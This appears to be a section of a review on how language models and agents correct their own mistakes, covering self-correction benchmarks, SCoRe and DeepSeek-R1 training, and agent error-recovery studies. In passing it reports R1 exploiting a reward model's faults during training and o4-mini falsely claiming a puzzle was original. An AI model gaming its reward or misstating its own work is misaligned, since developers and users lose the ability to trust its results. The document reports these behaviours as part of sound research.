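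A strong model has less to gain from revising its answers. DeepSeek corrected five wrong answers, so reviewing all its answers would raise its accuracy only if it changed fewer than five of its 470 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 could change up to 44 of its 332 right answers to wrong ones and still improve. Li did not measure how many right answers either model would have changed to wrong ones.

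### Feedback from outside the model

A software test provides information that a request for review lacks. Suppose a program should return the middle value of a list, and a test runs it on the numbers 3, 9 and 5. If the program forgets to sort the list, it returns 9 instead of 5, and these two values help the model locate the error. If the program passes, the model has no reason to revise it, so a correct program stays unchanged. Good tests thus serve the same purpose as the answer key in the 2023 experiments, and they are often available for software. They can still miss errors, since a program that returned 5 for every list would also pass this test.

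*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found that self-correction worked well on tasks with reliable external feedback, but it found no study in which feedback from a prompted language model had led to successful correction on general tasks. Similarly, in CorrectBench, the self-correction method Reflexion lowered the models' average GSM8K score by 18.8 points without external tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them. Reflexion's designers had built it to use tools, so the version without them was at a disadvantage.

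Outside information can also be wrong. Tie and colleagues classified a set of failures and attributed 22% of them to incorrect or outdated search results. CRITIC, another method that uses tools, lowered the average score on GSM8K by nine points.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) found that models had trouble finding mistakes in reasoning but could fix them when given their location. A small classifier trained on other kinds of tasks was better at finding the mistakes than a large model prompted to look for them.

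Li's experiment seems to contradict this. When the prompt included the supposed location of the error, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. However, the models had supplied these locations themselves, and many were probably wrong. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with them and five without.

### The same error in two places

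When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer begins the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply must have the knowledge to correct it.

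Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake added by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes by language models. The blind spot is the share of a model's correcting ability that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the right answer to 97.4% of the school problems when the error was the user's and 65.5% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot on that set is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, while reasoning models had little or none.

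Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The next table shows the 14 models' average percentage of correct final answers.

| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's own reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
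| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

So the models had much of the necessary knowledge, and adding "Wait" was enough to make them use it. But every reply in this test contained an error, so the results measure only how much "Wait" increases corrections, not how often it would make the models abandon right answers. After a right answer, it might lead a model to look for a mistake that isn't there, as GPT-3.5 did with Terry's yogurt.

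The two conditions differ in who made the error and also in whether the model has to continue. The model has to write a new reply after a user's message, but it can stop after "The answer is 3" in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these differences, and limits the claim to the error's place in the conversation.

### An explanation from training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, without false starts. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several data sets. In the ordinary data sets, at least half of the examples contained none. In OpenThoughts3, which consists of a reasoning model's written-out reasoning, the median was 170 per example.

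To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from another set of reasoning traces. The average blind spot shrank by 76%, although over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. On the school problems, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. The model's accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but part of the drop in the blind spot came from lower accuracy after a user's error, which fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Had it stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44%.

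Editing the model's activations had a similar effect. Tsui measured the average difference in activations between the two conditions, then shifted the activations towards the user-message condition while the model processed an error in its own reply. Llama 3.1 8B then solved up to 31.4% of the school problems, while shifts in a random direction made almost no difference. "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this direction, so it must work differently.

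### Errors that models made naturally

Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if they came from the user. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the data set, with 76 to 274 errors in each test. The blind spot of 64.5% therefore does not mean that models could correct 64.5% of their own mistakes if they tried.

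Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the inserted errors in school problems when they were in the user's message, but only 9.9% of its own errors from a collection of mathematics problems. The collection included olympiad problems, but the figure rose only to 12.4% when the hardest sets were excluded. A model can often solve the problems in which errors are inserted, but its own errors are more likely to occur on problems it doesn't know how to solve, so presenting them as someone else's work doesn't help much.

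Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to correct, because a different prompt might have led them to correct more. The sample also excludes errors the models corrected while writing. Still, in these models, which have seven to eight billion parameters, the blind spot accounts for only a small, measurable part of the uncorrected errors. Larger models may know how to correct more of their errors, but Tsui tested only small ones in this way.

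### Recovering in the middle of a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, report more favourable results for ordinary models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (fragments of text) of a solution. Another model then changed a detail, such as a number or an operation, and the original model continued from the altered text. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued the calculation with 1.5, then noted that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and corrected itself.

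Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.4% of GSM8K problems without an inserted error and 43.1% with one. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 95.1% to 41.8%. Three smaller models fell from around 90% to between 9% and 12%, while the reasoning model R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. The two large non-reasoning models therefore often recovered without being asked to check their work, but less than half the time.

This contradicts Tsui's results less than the two studies' titles suggest. Tsui also tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K problems with errors in their own replies. Llama solved 27.5%, fewer than in Silver and colleagues' test, but Qwen solved more, at 58.0%, so neither design is consistently easier. The studies differ mainly in what they compare these scores with. Silver and colleagues emphasise that ordinary models recover at all, while Tsui emphasises how much more often the same models correct a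 user.

The placement and type of error also matter. Silver and colleagues changed the beginning of a solution, so the model still had work to do and could notice a conflict with the problem as it continued. In Tsui's trivial questions, the wrong answer was already complete. Silver and colleagues warn that recovery may have been artificially easy in their tests because many of their changes were easy to check against the wording of the problem, as with Eliza's overtime rate. Comparing a number with the question is much easier than finding a flaw in a plan that the model chose itself.

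Huang and colleagues' measurement differed from both because their models reviewed a natural mixture of right and wrong answers without being told which were which. The final score therefore reflected right answers made wrong as well as wrong answers corrected. A model could correct many inserted errors and still lose accuracy in such a review, because its own errors are harder to correct and it can also make right answers wrong.

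## Models trained to check their own reasoning

Tsui traced the blind spot to training examples that rarely contain a false start. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found that an obvious remedy, training on examples of models correcting themselves, hardly worked (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*).

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. After each solution, it received a message that there might be an error and a request to correct it. The message was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. Before any extra training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

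### Why copying corrections fails

One method, STaR, keeps only the cases where the model corrected a wrong answer, and trains the model to imitate them. Another, Pair-SFT, builds artificial corrections by pairing a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The team also tried each method with extra examples where both answers were right. All figures in the table are percentages of the 500 test problems, and the last row shows the team's own method, SCoRe.

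| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with extra examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with extra examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Every STaR example started with a wrong answer, so the model had no training in keeping a right one, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. After Pair-SFT with the extra examples, by contrast, the second attempt never changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

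Distribution shift is the other cause. The examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. During Pair-SFT, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in programming, Pair-SFT raised the repair rate on another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

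### Two stages and a bonus

Reinforcement learning avoids this shift because the model trains on its own latest attempts. It answers each problem twice, and a program sets the reward by comparing the answers with the answer key. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed too. Both answers improved, but the model soon learned to repeat its first one. On the training problems, it could earn the full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and keeping it. Because the reward did not favour correction, the procedure was underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

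SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can then raise its reward only by improving the second attempt. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

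Under these totals, a corrected error earns more than two right answers, so training could also lead a model to get its first answer wrong. The results show no sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus. The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%. Leaving out the first stage lowered final accuracy by three points.

### Where SCoRe's gain came from

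Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the SCoRe-trained model's rose by 4.4. Most of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the other 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 30%, and corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%.

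In programming, by contrast, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe solved 52.4% of the 164 tasks in HumanEval on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. It repaired 15.2% of all the programs, up from 7.9% before training, which accounts for most of the improvement.

A second attempt also takes more computation. On MATH, a model that received the same kind of training for a single attempt scored 61.8%, and SCoRe's two attempts scored only 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems. But revision helped more than extra independent attempts did. A majority vote among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. In a similar comparison in 2023, debate between copies of GPT-3.5 did not beat majority voting.

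### Rewarding only the final answer

SCoRe trains a model to revise its answer when asked. Reasoning models do much of their checking inside one long answer, and this behavior can develop even if nobody asks for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its reasoning model R1, on problems with checkable answers.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program checked the final result of a mathematics problem or ran tests on a piece of code. The model earned a reward for a right answer and another for using the required format. The training procedure then compared each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with those of the other answers to the same question:

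*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format but only four are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage *A* of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, but if answers that include a useful check are correct more often, training will reinforce checking too.

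R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold, but the answers also became much longer, which would increase the count of most words.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's "aha moment" refers to a sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of the word "wait". The model hardly used the word early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. A higher length limit may explain the timing. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both accuracy and length jumped. With more room, a model can restart more often before it has to finish.

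In DeepSeek's example, an intermediate version of the model tries to solve √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. It squares both sides twice, which produces a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. The published example ends before the answer, so it doesn't show whether restarting led to a successful correction.

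Reinforcement learning may also have strengthened an existing behavior instead of creating a new one. DeepSeek acknowledges that the underlying model was trained on web pages containing much written-out reasoning, including many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark a point where the model reconsiders. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for an aha moment, with three conditions that cannot be checked by counting uses of "wait". The model must have consistently failed the problem earlier in training, it must have rarely changed strategy on that problem, and the new change must improve its accuracy.

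### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much visible checking contributes to accuracy. They tested eight reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters, including the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics datasets. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer. People checked a sample of 426 marks and judged 94% to be correct. The researchers counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

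Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful checking was, because most reflections followed an answer that was already right. A gain of a few percentage points can also eliminate a large share of the remaining errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer, its output was 29.9% shorter, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more errors. On the easiest set, its error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Part of this loss may be due to the small model used to determine when to stop, which could misclassify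 an intermediate result as an answer.

### Training on more reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why training on long solutions full of reflection helps if reflection rarely changes an answer. They took solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the solutions off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. All six sets had the same total length, so the first, with the shortest solutions, covered 6,754 problems, while the last covered only 3,405.

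Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on sets of solutions with different amounts of reflection. When Qwen3-8B had written the solutions, training on the set with the most reflection gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the set with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, although the models wrote thousands of extra tokens of reflection per solution. They suggest that the longer solutions help because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

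These solutions mostly confirmed right answers, so they could teach little about correcting wrong ones. A second experiment therefore used about 6,000 problems, each with one solution that contained a correction and one that contained only confirmations. The team varied the share of corrective solutions from 0% to 100%. The probability that a wrong answer led to a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no clear trend. Qwen3-8B, not the models being trained, made the errors that these solutions corrected, so the distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues found could explain this result.

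Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training and found that first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. Both models had already learned to write reflections by imitating other reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't show how checking develops in a model like R1-Zero.

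### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection excludes any correction a model makes before its first complete answer. If a model makes an arithmetic error in line 3, notices it in line 10 and gives its first answer in line 30, the correction counts as part of a successful first try. A restart mid-derivation, as in DeepSeek's example, would also count as part of the first try if no answer came before it.

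In Silver and colleagues' test, R1 usually recovered from an error inserted early in a solution, while small ordinary models rarely did. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve first answers partly by making models better at checking their work before answering. Checks after the answer may also find little because the model has already corrected the errors it could detect.

### Asking for a fuller check

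Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied how reasoning models check their own work. They labelled 277,534 steps, mostly with the help of another language model, in mathematical solutions by the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. When R1 reflected, it usually only reviewed earlier steps. It rarely looked for the cause of an error or changed strategy as a result.

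In one of the rare exceptions, R1 took a triangle's coordinates from the code for a diagram, which gave the triangle an area of 81. The problem stated that one part of the triangle alone had an area of 288. R1 identified the contradiction, worked out that the diagram used a different scale, and started again.

Checks after a first answer were less successful. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, each time by changing just the format. Alibaba's QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

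Chen and colleagues then selected 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off each solution after the wrong answer and added instructions and worked examples that guided the model to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change strategy. With this prompting, the models solved 43 of the 62 cases (reported as 69.3%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 79%.

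Every case began with a wrong answer, so the experiment could not measure how often the same instructions would turn a right answer into a wrong one. R1 would also have solved some of the problems by chance on a fresh attempt, since it solved 87% of the AIME problems in the wider data set. Chen and colleagues describe no comparison with a plain retry, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from fuller reflection.

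MiniMax-M2, a newer model from October 2025, checked its work more effectively. Its correct solutions contained a larger share of self-monitoring than its incorrect ones, which was not true of the earlier models. However, it still rarely looked for the causes of its errors.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which makes errors easier to define. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a more open task, in which models had to supply trick questions such as: "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 ..." The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test of this kind.

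Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 256 questions in 64 sessions. Each question had to pass three language-model judges, and only 59 did. After being told which questions had failed, the eight models replaced them in four ways: by simply retrying, or by using an explanation of the failure, keywords or instructions that the model had written for itself. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

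The models made four attempts to replace each of the 197 rejected questions, 788 in total, and about 28% succeeded. Of the 567 replacements that failed, 484 failed in the same way as before, which is 85.36% of the failures and about 61% of all attempts. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would produce a repeat rate of 74.69% among the failures. The models therefore repeated their errors more often than chance predicts, but only by about 11 percentage points.

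Most forms of reflection helped no more than another attempt. A plain retry succeeded on 54 questions, compared with 51 for keywords, 47 for instructions and 69 for explanations. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it did not come from the existing tests, and chose it again after it was rejected. Some repeated failures may be mistakes by the judges, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with people's.

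Training models to check this kind of work is hard because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to grade it. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek graded answers with a second model trained to predict which ones people would prefer. R1 could learn to exploit this model's faults, and in one run the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1* treats large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks like writing as an unsolved problem.

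Models that learn to check their reasoning on mathematics and code might still do so on other tasks. But the models often failed on Wu and colleagues' impossible everyday tasks, which suggests that the checking had only partly carried over by April 2026. The team had selected these tasks for difficulty.

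## Error recovery by agents over many steps

An agent builds each action on the results of earlier ones, so an error it doesn't correct can ruin the work that follows. Longer tasks offer more chances for error, so success depends more on correcting errors along the way.

Suppose that a share *e* of an agent's steps go wrong, that it repairs a share *r* of those errors, and that any unrepaired error ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

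(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If 1% of steps go wrong and the agent repairs nothing, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. If it repairs half its errors, this rises to about 61%. Over ten steps, the same repair rate raises completion only from about 90% to 95%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for how long a task can be if an agent is to complete it with probability *s*:

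*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of steps that are right, assuming no repairs, but it can equally be the share that are right after repairs. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of succeeding at a task of about 69 steps. Repairing half its errors doubles this to 138 steps, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 693.

These figures assume that every step has the same chance of going wrong, whatever happened before. In practice, some tasks are harder than others. If an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks without any repairs. Errors within a task can also affect each other, which makes long tasks harder than the formula suggests.

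### Earlier mistakes in the context

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total, without writing out any working. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

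Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs continued. A wrong total carried over from an earlier turn can't explain this, because the researchers graded only the change from one total to the next. If a model had reported 38 instead of 40 and the next word was worth 7, they counted 45 as correct.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context (the text a model receives as input) or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused part of the fall. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased, an effect they call self-conditioning.

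Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but like smaller models they became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. One possible reason is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong totals another wrong total is a likely continuation.

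Self-conditioning affects the 61% figure, which depends on the agent being as accurate after an error as before it. Even if the agent repairs an error, the mistake may stay in its context and make the next one more likely. The 37% figure is unaffected, because without repairs the first error already ruins the task.

Reasoning models did not show this effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they seem to have avoided the effect by working independently of them, which doesn't require noticing or correcting errors.

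Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 additions and Gemini about one in 540, so both would look almost perfect on a test of single additions.

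Telling models to check their previous total before each new turn helped less. It improved the Gemma3 models' accuracy at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Removing old turns from the context worked better. This suits keeping a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but would harm an agent that needs what it learned earlier. In the ARC games, for example, models did much better when the software preserved more of their earlier reasoning.

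To see whether real agents have the same problem, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because an agent can also repeat a mistake for the same reason it first made the mistake.

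### Errors on computers and websites

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied errors that agents made during ordinary test runs. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 records of agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models independently marked the errors in each record, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help.

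In one record, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

In 172 of the 725 repairs, the researchers found no point at which the agent recognised its error, so these were not self-correction in the full sense. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages although it already has the information it needs. If it eventually chooses the right product, the error ends, but the agent may never have detected it.

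Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks. Agents typically recognised an error after about one step, and the longer delays came between recognition and repair. The slowest repair took 78 steps. But these timings exclude the 678 errors that the agents never repaired. Agents may not have noticed many of those, so recognition could still be the main obstacle even though it caused little delay in successful repairs.

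The next table gives the results by model. The last column divides the number of unrepaired errors by the number of records.

| Model | Tasks | Records | Errors | Repaired | Unrepaired per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

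Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per record as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of those it made. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, Kimi 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%, so easier tasks don't explain the difference in repair rates. The median repair took two steps for all three models.

GPT-5's low figure is harder to interpret because the model worked on different tasks and with different agent software. Its records also lacked screenshots, so the researchers could have missed repairs that were visible only on the screen. All the models date from 2025 except Kimi K2.5, which dates from early 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

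### Whether repairs lead to finished tasks

Among the 727 records that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. One remaining error may be enough to block a task, which would explain why partial repair seems to bring no benefit. But a record with partial repair must contain at least two errors, so those tasks may also have been harder.

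The correlation between repair and completion may partly reflect task difficulty, since errors in easy tasks are probably easier to repair. To measure the effect of repairs, researchers would need to compare runs that were alike up to the error, some with a repair and some without.

The figures show that the compounding formula is too simple. Agents completed a fifth of the tasks in which they repaired none of their errors, so an unrepaired error doesn't always cause a task to fail. They also failed 40% of the tasks in which they repaired every error the researchers found.

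Duan and colleagues also found that, after repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse a successful repair. But the difference could arise because some types of error are easier to repair than others, and an agent that has repaired one error has already shown that it can handle that type. The first repair didn't stop some agents from making the same type of error again.

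A supervisor who could predict which errors an agent will repair would need to step in only for the rest. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict this for the desktop tasks at the moment an error occurred. It was right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent, while a language model given the same information was right 67% to 76% of the time. They did not test whether using these predictions to decide when to step in helped.

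### A smaller model that rarely recovered

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, report a much lower recovery rate for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from 2025. They ran it on BFCL-v3, which tests the use of software functions over several turns, and on τ²-Bench, where an agent deals with customers under a company's rules. A larger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the runs and found errors in 84% of them and in about one step in five. Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7% of the wrong steps and corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs with errors.

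The difference between this 18.7% and ReInBench's 52% can't be attributed to model size alone. Duan and colleagues counted repeated failed attempts at the same thing as one error, whereas Li and Cai counted each wrong step. An agent that fails four times and then gives up therefore adds one unrepaired error to Duan and colleagues' count and four to Li and Cai's.

GPT-5.6 Terra may also have judged the runs too strictly. On τ²-Bench, it flagged errors in 96% of the runs and judged them fully corrected in only 3.4% of those, which leaves about 7% of runs without an uncorrected error. But Qwen3-8B passes about a third of the benchmark's tasks, so many of the flagged errors must have been harmless or not errors at all.

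Li and Cai then trained the model to recover. Their method, ReflectPO, picks out runs in which the agent did badly or kept repeating itself, restores the simulated environment to a point after the trouble began, and lets the agent continue with a hint from a stronger model. If the new ending earns a higher reward, training makes those actions more likely. The training text omits the hint, so the agent has to learn to recover without it.

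Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share that the agent repaired. This resembles the results in mathematics, where such training mainly improved first answers. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ReflectPO increased the share of repaired steps by 2.5 percentage points and the share of fully corrected runs by 2.7 points.

Li and Cai give an example of a successful recovery. A user wanted a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan, which the agent had to set in dollars. The agent requested the conversion and set the limit at the same time, so it entered 20,000 instead of 2,857.14. The software accepted the figure and returned no error. In its next reasoning step, the agent noticed that 20,000 was the amount in yuan and corrected the limit.

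### Recovery built into the software

Developers can also use the software around a model to manage its recovery from errors. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current sub-goal on top. When the agent starts a sub-goal, and again after a failure or an important change, the program prompts the model to check whether the sub-goal still serves the task and whether it is possible yet.

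Suppose an agent has to send a message but hasn't logged in. If the model reports this, the program puts "log in" on top of the stack, and the agent returns to the message afterwards. If the agent fails repeatedly, the program prompts the model for the cause. The program may then add a missing step, let the agent try again, or drop the sub-goal and return to the one below.

In one method, the same model acts, checks its work and diagnoses its failures. On AppWorld, a test of coding tasks, this method raised success by up to 22 percentage points over ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Removing either the checks or the diagnosis lowered performance, sometimes below that of ReAct. The checks could draw on error messages and other results of the model's actions, which were not available in the intrinsic self-correction that often failed in earlier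 studies.

### Omissions that cause no error message

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 14 agents in a shared survival game for seven hours. The agents had to find food, make tools, build shelters and fight monsters. They used recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The game rejected impossible actions, such as building on unsuitable ground.

Nearly all the agents overcame these explicit errors. Every agent that ran out of food found some, and every agent that tried to build in the wrong place eventually found a valid site. But this measure does not count attempts, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections for invalid sites before it succeeded. Rejected attempts carried little penalty in this game, so an agent could succeed by trying repeatedly without working out what was wrong.

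Agents were less reliable when nothing showed that a step was missing. The game's guide covers building a shelter from 37 pieces and, on the same page, fitting a door lock, which needs only two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents finished the shelter, which took hundreds of actions, with a counter showing how many pieces were in place. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted a lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities once the counter reached 37.

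Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents working towards the shelter, but also led two of them to treat it as finished when the count was complete. The study covered five agents in one run, so it is closer to a case report than a measurement. The agents were also free to choose their own goals, so leaving the door unlocked may have been deliberate.

### An agent that ran a shop

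The errors in these studies occurred in tests that lasted hours at most. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, stocked the shelves. The full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes.

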